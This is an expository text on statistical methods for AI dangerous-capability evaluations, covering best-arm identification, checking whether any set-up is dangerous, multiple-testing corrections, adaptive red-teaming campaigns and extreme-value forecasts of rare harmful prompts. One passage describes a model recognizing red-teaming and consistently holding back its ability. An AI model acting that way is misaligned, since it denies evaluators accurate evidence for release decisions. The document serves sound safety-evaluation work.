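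Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. Each set-up is an arm, and the evaluator decides after each run which arm to try next. Fixed-budget and fixed-confidence designs differ more with several arms than with one, and researchers have only recently worked out how they compare.

### Gaps and hardness

Suppose an evaluator has three set-ups for a suite of hacking tasks and draws a task at random for each run. Set-up A succeeds 30% of the time, B 20% and C 5%, but the evaluator doesn't know these rates.

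An arm's gap, Δ, is the difference between its success rate and the best one. B has a gap of 0.10 and C a gap of 0.25. The number of runs it takes to tell two rates apart is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the work. Adding up this quantity for the losing arms gives a measure of how hard the whole problem is:

*H* = 1/0.10² + 1/0.25² = 100 + 16 = 116.

Most of the difficulty comes from B, because its rate is close to the best. A fourth set-up with a rate of 29% would add 10,000 to the sum. *H* is used to compare the difficulty of problems and does not directly give the number of runs needed. Some definitions also include a term for the best arm, calculated from the smallest gap, which makes the sum 216 in this example.

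### How many runs fixed confidence requires

A fixed-confidence method must choose the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true rates are. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a lower bound on the average number of runs that any such method needs:

E[τ] ≥ *T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

Here kl(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)). This is the average evidence one run gives against a rate of *y* when the true rate is *x*, on the same logarithmic scale as the SPRT's score. For δ = 5%, kl(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65, which is also the average final score in Wald's approximation for the running example.

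The other factor, *T*, depends on the true rates. Before naming A, the evaluator has to rule out every set of rates in which A is not the best. The hardest to rule out are near ties, such as A and B both succeeding about 25% of the time. The evidence against each of these alternatives depends on how the evaluator divides the runs:

1/*T* = max over *w* of [ min over λ of Σ *w*ₐ kl(μₐ, λₐ) ],

where *w*ₐ is the share of runs given to arm *a*, μₐ is its true rate and λₐ is its rate under the alternative. In words, the best division is the one that gives the most evidence per run against the alternative that is hardest to exclude.

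In the example, the best division gives about 47% of the runs to A, 49% to B and the rest to C. Each run then adds about 0.0065 to the evidence, so *T* is about 154 and the bound is 409 runs. Any method that is right 95% of the time on every problem must therefore average at least 409 runs on this one.

*H* and *T* can give different impressions when successes are rare. If the three rates were 3%, 2% and 0.5%, *H* would be a hundred times larger, but the bound would grow only about thirteenfold, to roughly 5,300 runs. The bound grows less because rare outcomes vary less, which *H* does not account for.

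### Track-and-Stop

Nobody can use the best division from the start, since it depends on the unknown rates. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates it along the way. After each run, the evaluator

1. calculates the best division as if the success rates observed so far were the true ones;
2. chooses the arm that is furthest below its ideal share, unless some arm has had fewer than roughly √*t* of the *t* runs so far, in which case that arm goes next;
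3. compares the leading arm with each rival, using a likelihood ratio that measures how much better the data fit if the leader really is ahead.

The second step prevents a few unlucky early runs from permanently excluding a good arm. Testing stops when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds ln(2*t*(*K* − 1)/δ) for every rival, where *K* is the number of arms.

As δ approaches zero, the average length of Track-and-Stop approaches the lower bound on every problem, but at ordinary error rates it can be well above the bound. With three arms and δ = 5%, evidence that grows by 0.0065 per run reaches the stopping threshold after about 1,840 runs, more than four times the bound. Garivier and Kaufmann also suggest a lower threshold, ln((1 + ln *t*)/δ), which would stop the test after about 780 runs. They had not proved that it keeps the error below δ, but in their simulations even this threshold seemed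 higher than necessary.

In one of those simulations, five arms had success rates of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, and δ was 10%. Track-and-Stop averaged about 1,400 runs, against a lower bound of about 575. A racing method, which tests all surviving arms equally and drops those that are clearly worse, took 3,334 runs. Racing wastes runs because it must test the last two arms equally, even when testing the leader more often would be more efficient.

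*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) describes a second line of research, which holds the error limit δ fixed and lets the gap between the top two arms shrink. The methods that are best in this line of research may not be best in the first. The second may be more relevant to an evaluator comparing similar prompts with a 5% error limit.

### Successive Rejects

For a fixed budget of *n* runs, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a simple method called Successive Rejects. It has *K* − 1 phases. In phase *k*, the evaluator brings every surviving arm up to

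*n*ₖ = (*n* − *K*) / [*L*(*K* + 1 − *k*)]

runs, rounded up, and then drops the arm with the lowest observed success rate. The constant *L* is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*, which keeps the total within the budget.

With three arms, *L* is 4/3. If the budget is 400 runs, the evaluator runs each set-up 100 times and drops the worst, which will almost certainly be C. The evaluator then runs the other two 49 more times each and picks whichever has the higher success rate over its 149 runs. The whole search takes 398 runs.

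For true rates of 30%, 20% and 5%, this procedure picks the wrong set-up about 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% when the runs are divided equally. The advantage grows with the number of weak set-ups. With 1,000 runs and ten set-ups, eight of them at 5%, Successive Rejects reduces the error rate from 5.0% to 0.9%, because the two strongest set-ups get 204 runs each instead of 100.

Audibert and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong choice is at most

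[*K*(*K* − 1)/2] × exp(−(*n* − *K*)/(*L* × *H*₂)).

Another measure of hardness, *H*₂, is the largest value of a losing arm's rank, counted from the best arm, divided by its squared gap. Here it is 2/0.10² = 200. The proof uses the fact that at least one of the *k* worst arms remains in phase *k*. The best arm can be eliminated in that phase only if its observed mean is no higher than that arm's, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this.

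The bound is very loose. At 400 runs it is 68%, while the actual error probability is 2.2%, and it doesn't fall to 5% until 1,095 runs. Part of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also made the confidence sequences for rare events so wide.

The same paper introduced UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration). It gives each arm a score equal to its observed success rate plus √(*a*/*s*), where *s* is the number of runs the arm has had, and always runs the arm with the highest score. An arm can therefore score highly by succeeding often or by having had few runs. Unlike Successive Rejects, UCB-E requires the evaluator to set a constant, *a*, which controls how much the score favors arms with few runs. Its best value depends on the hardness sum, which the evaluator doesn't know. If *a* is too small, UCB-E may stop running the best arm after a bad start.

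### Which design is harder?

Successive Rejects needs about 270 runs to bring its error on the three set-ups down to 5%, while any fixed-confidence method needs at least 409 runs on average. The fixed-confidence method needs more because it would also have to be right 95% of the time if A and B were almost tied, so it must collect enough evidence to show that they aren't.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the designs for two arms as the permitted error becomes very small. If results are normally distributed and the evaluator knows the two averages but not which arm has which, an ordinary fixed-size test needs four times as many observations as the SPRT does on average. If the averages are unknown, the best fixed-budget and fixed-confidence methods need the same number. For success-or-failure results with unknown rates, the best fixed-budget method for a given pair of rates needs fewer observations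 than the best fixed-confidence method, by about 0.6% for rates of 30% and 20% and about 10% for rates of 1% and 0.1%.

A fixed budget can be at a disadvantage when there are many arms. If the evaluator knows *H* in advance, the error can shrink at a rate of order exp(−*n*/*H*). Alexandra Carpentier and Andrea Locatelli proved in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that without this knowledge, every method has some problem on which the error is at least of order exp(−*n*/(*H* ln *K*)). Reaching the same error on that problem takes a budget larger by a factor of order ln *K*, where ln *K* is 2.3 for ten arms and 4.6 for a hundred. A fixed-confidence method avoids this increase because it can keep testing when a problem turns out to be hard.

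Their result also shows that Successive Rejects is as good as possible on the worst problems, apart from constant factors. Those constants are large, with a factor of 400 in the proof's exponent, so the theorem describes how the error changes as budgets grow but has little bearing on a search of a few hundred runs.

### No single best fixed-budget method

In the fixed-confidence setting, each problem has a limit that no method can beat, and Track-and-Stop approaches it on every problem. Theorists call such a limit a complexity, and researchers wanted one for fixed budgets too. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget problem has one, and explained why two natural candidates fail in general. One was the fixed-confidence limit. The other was the performance of the best fixed allocation, the division of runs that someone who already knew the true rates would choose in advance.

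*On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves that no complexity exists for two success-or-failure arms. The best way to divide the budget between them depends on their success rates, and no single method achieves the best possible error rate for every pair. The paper also proves that no complexity exists for normally distributed results with a variance of 1, but only when there are at least e^(80/3) (about 380 billion) arms.

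*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves that, with three or more arms, every fixed-budget method performs worse than the best fixed allocation on at least one problem. The proof covers a broad family of distributions, including those for success-or-failure results.

Goldberger's argument uses several problems that require incompatible allocations. With three arms, matching the best fixed allocation on one problem would take 100% of the runs for the first two arms, and matching it on another would take 17% for the third. An adaptive method can't avoid this conflict by adjusting to the results, because on either problem an unlucky series of results can look as if it came from the same third problem, in which a different arm is best. The method can't tell which problem it faces, so it divides its runs the same way in both cases, and the shares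 it would need add up to 117%.

For any method, then, there is at least one problem on which it needs at least 17% more runs than the best fixed allocation to reach the same very small error. The minimum is 42% for five arms and 80% for ten. So no method can match the best fixed allocation on every problem, but a method can still safely improve on equal division. Goldberger cites work by Imbens and colleagues, whose elimination method does at least as well as equal division on every problem with three or more normally distributed arms of equal variance.

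### Turning a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one

The same year, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. They proved it by constructing FC2FB, a procedure that converts any suitable fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one.

In the simplest case, the evaluator knows how long the original method takes. Suppose it finishes within 1,000 runs with probability 99% and gives a wrong answer at most 1% of the time. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the evaluator can accept the method's answer if it finishes and pick an arm at random if it doesn't. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time.

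The running time depends on the unknown gaps, so FC2FB divides the budget into equal stages and restarts the original method in each one. The first stage allows only an extremely small error probability, and later stages allow larger ones, for example 1/16, then 1/4, then 1/2. The evaluator accepts the first answer returned before its stage runs out. An early stage will finish if the problem is easy, but a hard problem needs the larger error probability of a later stage.

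If the original method needs about *A* ln(1/δ) runs for an error probability of δ, FC2FB needs that number multiplied by logarithmic factors, and the evaluator does not need to know *A*. Those factors can matter at small budgets. With the recommended settings, FC2FB would split 3,000 runs on the three set-ups into nine stages of 333 runs. Even a method that met the Garivier–Kaufmann bound exactly would average 366 runs at an error limit of 1/16, which is more than a stage allows. Successive Rejects would choose the right set-up almost every time with the same 3,000 runs. FC2FB is more useful for structured problems, such as those where each arm's success rate depends on known features, because the best earlier fixed-budget guarantees for them were weaker.

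The two results are compatible because they address different questions. Degenne and Goldberger tested whether one method can match an exact rate on every problem, so a shortfall of 17% rules it out. Balagopalan and colleagues disregard logarithmic factors, which can be much larger than 17% and include the ln *K* that Carpentier and Locatelli found. The benchmarks also differ, because the best fixed allocation is chosen with the rates already known, whereas a fixed-confidence method starts without them and must also reach the required confidence in its answer. Balagopalan and colleagues state that they do not claim a universally optimal fixed-budget method exists.

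### Choosing among real models and prompts

Fixed-budget searches already work well on ordinary benchmarks. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) used UCB-E to find the best of 103 to 205 models or prompts, and tried a version that estimates untested results from patterns across models and questions. Their approach identified the top option with 5–15% of the usual resources. They also calculated the hardness sum for each comparison, which was possible only because they had the full results.

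| Options compared | Number of options | Questions | Hardness sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 154 | 805 | 966 |
| The same, without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 | 805 | 4,462 |
| Models and sampling settings on PIQA (physical reasoning) | 103 | 1,000 | 10,273 |
| Models and sampling settings on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 122 | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| Prompts for one model on PIQA | 177 | 1,546 | 66,284 |
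| Prompts for one model on GSM8K | 205 | 784 | 107,445 |

Removing one outstanding model made the AlpacaEval problem more than four times harder. Prompts were harder to separate than models, probably because many prompts perform almost equally well. The last row has 160,720 possible prompt-question pairs. After testing all of them, the evaluator would know exactly which prompt is best, but UCB-E's theoretical guarantee would still be vacuous.

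Filling in untested results with biased predictions can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong winner. Tolochinsky and colleagues' method, PULSE, corrects for the bias by comparing its predictions with real scores on randomly chosen questions. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) suggests that an evaluator choosing among prompts may prefer Successive Rejects because it has no constants to tune.

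### A winner without a certificate

The 95% in the PULSE experiments is the success rate over many searches for which the researchers already knew the right answer. An evaluator with a new model runs only one search, without knowing the answer. Ling and colleagues note that a fixed-budget method may return only the winning setting.

The 2.2% error rate of Successive Rejects likewise applies only if the true rates are 30%, 20% and 5%. If A and B succeeded 26% and 24% of the time, the same 400-run search would pick the wrong one about 35% of the time. The evaluator could not tell from the procedure which case applied.

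The evaluator can check for a certificate after the search, because Track-and-Stop's stopping threshold is valid however the runs were divided. Suppose the search ends with 45 successes in 149 runs for A, 30 in 149 for B and 5 in 100 for C. For an error limit of 5%, the evidence has to exceed 10.4. The evidence that A is better than C is about 14, but the evidence that A is better than B is only 2.0. The evaluator can therefore certify that A is better than C, but can only say that A is probably better than B.

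For elicitation, a fixed budget usually makes more sense than a fixed confidence level, unless the evaluator has to defend the claim that one particular set-up is the best. A wrong choice is likely only when two set-ups perform similarly, and then it lowers the success rate only slightly. In a final comparison with 149 runs of each set-up, the risk of choosing the wrong one lowers the expected success rate by less than one percentage point, whatever the gap between them. Certifying that a set-up with a 30% success rate is better than one with a 29% rate would take at least 44,000 runs on average.

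The evaluator should not use the search results to estimate the chosen set-up's success rate, because it was chosen partly for its good luck in those runs. If five set-ups all succeed 20% of the time and each gets 100 runs, the best observed rate will average nearly 25%. For a capability report, the evaluator should run fresh trials of the chosen set-up and apply one of the earlier stopping rules to those trials alone. The resulting estimate covers only that set-up. Another one on the list may also pass the danger threshold, and a prompt that nobody has written yet may do better.

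## Checking whether any setting is dangerous

A release decision often depends only on whether *any* set-up reaches the danger threshold. Proving which of two similar set-ups is better can take tens of thousands of trials, even if both are far above that threshold.

### The bad-arm existence problem

Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019) study this question in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, motivated by medical scans. One kind of cancer scan measures 10,000 to 40,000 points of tissue at up to ten seconds each, and a single cancerous point is enough for a diagnosis.

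Their problem has *K* arms and two thresholds, an upper one θ_U and a lower one θ_L. An arm is positive if its rate is at or above θ_U, negative if its rate is below θ_L, and neutral otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method must return "positive" if at least one arm is positive and "negative" if every arm is negative. If the arm with the highest rate is neutral, either result is allowed. In the running example, θ_U is the dangerous rate of 1% and θ_L is the acceptable rate of 0.1%.

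Without the neutral zone, the test might never end. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, use a single threshold and prove that if every arm is exactly at that threshold, a test with error limit δ stops with probability at most 2δ. At δ = 5%, the evaluator would have at least a 90% chance of testing forever. With two thresholds, Tabata and colleagues can guarantee a maximum number of trials for each arm.

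### One set-up can raise the alarm, but all of them must be cleared

Tabata and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of trials for each answer. Let *c* be kl(δ, 1 − δ), the same factor as in the best-arm bound (2.65 at δ = 5%), and let μ₁ be the highest success rate.

- If some arm is positive, E[τ] > *c* / kl(μ₁, θ_L).
- If every arm is negative, E[τ] > Σₐ *c* / kl(μₐ, θ_U).

The first bound depends on one arm, while the second sums a term for every arm. Suppose the evaluator has 50 set-ups, each of them an arm. If the most dangerous one succeeds exactly 1% of the time, the first bound is 188 trials. If all 50 succeed at the acceptable rate of 0.1%, the second bound is about 19,700 trials.

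The simplest way to clear a model is to require 299 trials without a success in each of the 50 set-ups, or 14,950 trials in all. Suppose the model succeeds half the time in one set-up and never in the other 49. An evaluator who finishes each set-up before starting the next, in random order, will need about 7,300 trials on average to see the first success. Cycling through the set-ups, one trial of each at a time, reduces that average to about 76. Both orders take 14,950 trials if the model never succeeds, so cycling is better unless switching between set-ups takes a lot of time or money.

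The bound of 188 trials leaves out this search, because it describes an evaluator who already knows where to look. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, study a version in which the evaluator must also name an arm above a single threshold, μ₀. Their analysis was tight when only one arm qualified. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, extend it to several. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the cost is the smallest value, over the *j* ranks of qualifying arms, of

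ln(1/δ)/(μⱼ − μ₀)² + *H*(*j*), where *H*(*j*) = (1/*j*) Σₐ 1/max{(μⱼ − μₐ)², (μₐ − μ₀)²}.

The first term is the number of samples needed to confirm that the *j*-th highest arm is above the threshold. The second is the number needed to find an arm at least that good, and it doesn't depend on δ. Dividing by *j* accounts for the search being easier when more arms qualify. In a random ordering of 50 set-ups, the average position of the first dangerous one is 25.5 if only one is dangerous and 4.6 if ten are.

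The theory is more useful for understanding what affects the number of trials than for predicting that number. With 50 arms, the logarithmic factors on the search term in the upper bound exceed 1,000. Li and Cheung also explain why an evaluator shouldn't treat the threshold as one more arm and run a best-arm search. Such a search uses trials to compare arms with confidence, which this question doesn't require.

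### When multiple tests need a correction

The single claim "all 50 are below 1%" needs no correction for multiple testing. For a false all-clear, a dangerous set-up would have to pass its own test, and requiring the other 49 to pass as well can only make that less likely. The same reasoning applies to a release that depends on clean runs for all 20 capabilities.

Declaring the model dangerous requires a stricter error limit than clearing it, because any of the 50 set-ups can cause a false alarm. If the model's success rate is an acceptable 0.1% in every set-up, it will succeed about 15 times in 14,950 trials, so a rule that stops at the first success will almost certainly fail the model. Tabata and colleagues therefore allow an error of δ when clearing an arm but only δ/*K* when declaring it positive. The stopping rule of Kaufmann and colleagues has the same asymmetry.

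In the running example, applying this correction to the conservative SPRT raises the likelihood ratio for declaring danger from 20 to 1,000 and leaves the ratio for clearing a set-up at 1/20. A clean run still takes 332 trials. A set-up that succeeds half the time now usually needs four successes instead of two to be declared dangerous, so it takes about eight trials on average instead of four. If all 50 set-ups have the acceptable rate, clearing the model takes about 22,000 trials on average. A fixed design with the same error limits would need 1,049 trials per set-up, or 52,450 in all, and would clear a set-up with up to five successes.

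The evaluator can also combine evidence for danger across set-ups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of doing this when every stream of data produces one observation at a time. The standard correction uses only the stream with the most evidence and requires about ln *K* more log evidence from it. Averaging the likelihood ratios, or other e-values, never takes longer, since the average includes the largest one. Multiplying them works best when many streams are off target, but the other streams can cancel out the evidence from a single bad one. With 250 simulated streams, the product was fastest when 75% were off target, but failed to raise an alarm in 1,000 steps when very few were. Giving the average and the product equal weight came close to the better method in both cases. Dangerous capabilities may appear in only one or two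 set-ups, so the average is the safer choice if the evaluator uses just one method.

Separate claims that clear individual set-ups, such as "set-up 1 is below 1%" and "set-up 2 is below 1%", also need a multiple-testing correction, just as separate claims about capabilities do. Besides the Bonferroni correction, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a Simes correction, and both can be applied to set-ups.

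With 50 set-ups, Bonferroni requires 688 clean trials of each. The Simes test instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the *i*-th is at most 5% × *i*/50 for any *i*. By itself, the test can show only that at least one set-up is below the threshold, which isn't enough to justify release. In 1988 Yosef Hochberg published a procedure based on it that supports claims about individual set-ups. If *f* set-ups fail, each of the others needs a p-value of at most 5%/(*f* + 1) to pass.

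| What the evaluator wants to claim | Clean trials per set-up | Trials for 50 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 are below 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| Each that passes is below 1%, by Bonferroni | 688 | 34,400 |
| The same, by Hochberg, if none fails | 299 | 14,950 |
| The same, by Hochberg, if one fails | 368 | 18,400 |

Hochberg's procedure needs fewer trials when nearly every set-up passes, but the evaluator has to choose the number of trials before knowing how many set-ups will fail. It also requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. Fresh trials of separate set-ups can meet that condition. The condition may not hold if the evaluator scores one run for two capabilities and work on the first leaves the model fewer tokens for the second. Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related.

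### Choosing the next set-up to test

The best way to divide the trials depends on whether a dangerous arm exists. Kaufmann and colleagues show that if one does, nearly all trials should go to the most dangerous arm as δ approaches zero. If none exists, each arm's share should be proportional to 1/kl(μₐ, threshold), so the arms closest to the threshold get the most trials. For example, with a threshold of 1%, a set-up that succeeds 0.4% of the time should get about four times as many trials as one that never succeeds.

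Two familiar methods each handle only one of these cases. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for every arm from its Bayesian posterior and runs the arm with the highest draw. It soon concentrates on the arm with the highest success rate, which wastes trials if that arm is safe and the others still need clearing. Running the arm with the highest upper confidence bound works well for clearing a model, but uses too many trials on other arms when one is dangerous.

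Murphy sampling modifies Thompson sampling by discarding any set of draws in which every rate is below the threshold and drawing again. If an arm is dangerous, this soon makes almost no difference. If none is, the arm above the threshold in a set that is kept is usually one with little evidence yet that its rate is below the threshold, and that arm gets the next trial. Kaufmann and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that the share of trials given to each arm approaches the best division in both cases.

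In simulations with normally distributed results, Murphy sampling stopped sooner than the confidence-bound method when there were ten arms, some on each side of the threshold. With five arms, all on the safe side, the two performed about equally and Thompson sampling did far worse. None of the tests gave a wrong answer, which suggests that the stopping rules were stricter than necessary. The proof also applies only in the limit of very small error probabilities. Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, point out that the proof gives no upper bound on the average number of trials.

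Tabata and colleagues use a simpler rule, APT_P, which runs the set-up with the highest value of √*n* × (observed rate − θ), where *n* is the set-up's number of trials and θ is a point slightly above the middle of the neutral zone. For the 50 set-ups, θ is about 0.57%. The rule cycles through the list until a set-up succeeds, then stays with it. If that set-up doesn't succeed again, the rule moves on once it has had about 175 trials. Combined with the corrected SPRT, APT_P would flag the set-up that succeeds half the time after about 81 trials, compared with 363 for continued cycling. The order of trials doesn't affect the error guarantee, because each set-up's score depends only on its own trials.

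In a simulation with 100 arms, thresholds of 10% and 30%, and a 1% error limit, APT_P showed the expected asymmetry:

| Arms with a rate above θ | Average trials with APT_P | Average trials with an upper-confidence-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,650 | 15,440 |
| 1 | 920 | 2,430 |
| 25 | 50 | 280 |

With success rates based on advertising clicks, APT_P was fastest when one of 20 arms was above θ, but another method was fastest when four or more were. An evaluator who uses the paper's selection rule should not also use its stopping rule, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality. Under that stopping rule, clearing one of the 50 set-ups at a 1% threshold would take about 81,000 clean trials instead of 332.

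A fixed budget is much less suitable for checking whether any setting is dangerous than for finding the best arm. Degenne proved that for every fixed-budget method, there are problems on which it needs about *K* times as many trials as the best fixed allocation to reach the same very small error, where *K* is the number of set-ups. By that worst-case measure, dividing the trials equally is as good as any method. With 50 set-ups the factor is about 50, whereas Goldberger's minimum shortfall for finding the best of ten arms was 80%.

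Adapting to the results can still help on particular problems. Jourdan and Réda developed a method similar to APT_P that works with either a fixed budget or a fixed confidence level. When no arm is above the threshold, their error bound depends on every arm's distance from it, while the bound for equal division treats every arm as if it were as close as the closest one. But the constant in their bound is nine times larger, so their bound is better only when the distances are very unequal. In simulations based on 18 stem-cell treatments, with budgets of up to 200 trials, adaptive methods were better than equal division at finding a treatment that met the target.

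### Settings that nobody listed

These guarantees cover only the set-ups on the list. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) says his work with a team at Anthropic aims to show that a model won't be dangerous "under a wide variety of conditions", which he calls a very hard claim to support.

An evaluator who draws the set-ups at random from a defined population can extend the result to that population. If 50 random set-ups each have 299 clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of the population is dangerous. But evaluators usually write their lists of set-ups by hand, and an attacker would search for any dangerous ones that remain.

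Extending the claim to unlisted set-ups therefore requires a margin of safety, as does any claim that the model is unable to cause harm. UK AISI says that confidence in such a claim should fall as results approach the threshold. If one listed set-up succeeds 0.5% of the time, a modest improvement to its prompt might raise that to 1%.

The list may also grow after release, for example through better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), which *Safety Cases* mentions. Adding a 51st set-up to the single claim takes another 299 clean trials and no correction, but someone has to think of testing that set-up.

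## Red-teaming that adapts to what it finds

Attackers look for prompts and tools that nobody has listed. Red-teamers try to find them before release, using the model's response to each probe to design the next one. *CART* (2026) describes an automated version that starts with a broad range of tests, follows weaknesses as they appear and varies its probes to avoid repeating the same wording. This version found more failures than a fixed set of tests for every model where a comparison was possible, but these results do not estimate how often the models would fail in real use.

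Repeated trials can be used to estimate a success rate because the rate is the same in every trial and no trial affects another. In an adaptive search, the 300th probe may be far more likely to succeed than the first, because the tester has learned from the 299 before it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a search for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is under a distribution of prompts chosen in advance.

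### What a run of failed probes can show

Suppose a tester sends 299 probes, designing each one using the earlier responses, and none succeeds. If these were independent trials of one set-up, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. But here each probe *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ of succeeding, given everything the tester has seen so far, so there is no single success rate.

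A bet like those in an e-process still gives an upper bound on the average of the *p*ᵢ. A gambler who starts with one unit, multiplies it by 1/(1 − *p*ᵢ) after each failure and loses everything at the first success is playing a fair game, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Nobody can calculate the gambler's money, because the *p*ᵢ are unknown, but if it stays below 20 units through 299 failures, the average of the *p*ᵢ must be below 1%.

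That average covers only the probes the tester sent. The same record could come from 298 probes with no chance of success followed by one with an even chance, and the next probe might be better still. Since an attacker would use the best probes available, the bound is of little help in deciding whether to release the model.

### Treating the campaign as the trial

Kaur avoids this problem by counting the whole campaign as one trial. The relevant quantity is then the elicitation rate, the probability that a complete campaign gets the harmful behavior out of a model. Let *q*₁ be this rate for a dangerous model and *q*₀ the rate for an acceptable one. The evidence for safety from *n* independent failed campaigns is

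*n* × | log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)] | bits,

where each bit halves the odds of danger. This is the likelihood ratio for a clean run, with campaigns in place of prompts.

If *q*₁ is 0.90 and *q*₀ is 0.10, a campaign fails against a dangerous model 10% of the time and against an acceptable one 90% of the time. One failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%. Two failed campaigns divide the odds by 81, and there is a 1% chance that both would fail against a dangerous model.

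Suppose *q*₁ is still 0.90 but *q*₀ is 0.85. This could happen if expert testers supplied most of the skill themselves and would reach the hidden file with almost any model. Five failed campaigns then provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single failed campaign in the previous example. With an acceptable model, all five would fail only about once in 13,000 evaluations. A successful campaign is even less informative than a failed one, since it raises the odds of danger by only 6%.

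Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them for any real procedure. They show why a high attack success rate doesn't make a campaign a good test. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both dangerous and acceptable models, its failure provides no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

If each campaign counts as one trial, the earlier stopping rules apply again, but the evaluator also needs a rule for ending each campaign. A team allowed to continue until it succeeds will have a higher elicitation rate against both kinds of model than a team limited to two weeks, so rates measured in two-week campaigns do not reliably predict rates in open-ended ones.

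### Measuring the campaign with a positive control

The evaluator estimates *q*₁ by running the same campaign on a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

Estimating *q*₁ well takes many campaigns. If five out of five succeed against the reference model, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 0.55. With *q*₁ at that bound and *q*₀ at 0.10, a failed campaign against the new model provides 1 bit of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits if *q*₁ were 0.90. Raising the lower bound to 0.90 takes 29 successes in a row, which would take more than a year if two-week campaigns were run one after another.

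The acceptable rate, *q*₀, is harder to estimate because the evaluator needs a reference model known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound when no good estimate is available, which is the cautious choice. If five campaigns against an acceptable reference model all fail, the 95% upper bound on *q*₀ is 0.45. Combined with the lower bound of 0.55 on *q*₁, this reduces the evidence from a failed campaign to 0.29 bits.

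The control overstates *q*₁ if the new model, unlike the reference model, recognizes the test and holds back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model recognizes red-teaming and holds back every time, while *q*₁ and *q*₀ are otherwise 0.90 and 0.10. Two failed campaigns then cut the odds of danger by a factor of 7.4 instead of 81, and further failures can't lower the odds any more.

The limit arises because a model that holds back in one campaign will hold back in all of them, so the campaigns are no longer independent. Kaur argues more generally, using information theory, that if everything the evaluator observes depends on a single policy the model adopts once it detects a test, that policy limits the total evidence, however many tests there are. More campaigns can reduce the effect of bad luck, but they can't reveal a model that consistently hides its ability.

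### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

An evaluator can try to predict what more testing would find instead of running it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still have a *p* of one in a million. From these measurements, they forecast how high *p* will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

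The method has three steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest.
2. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed, where *n* is the number expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail of these scores approaches this shape.

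Suppose one tested prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, and if the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again. The forecast is therefore that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. The developer would expect a prompt above the 1% danger threshold after release, although none of the 1,000 tested prompts came near it.

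Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts with results from up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the risk from all prompts together. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

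| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure across all prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so the average error of 1.7 means a factor of 50. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. To produce that average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

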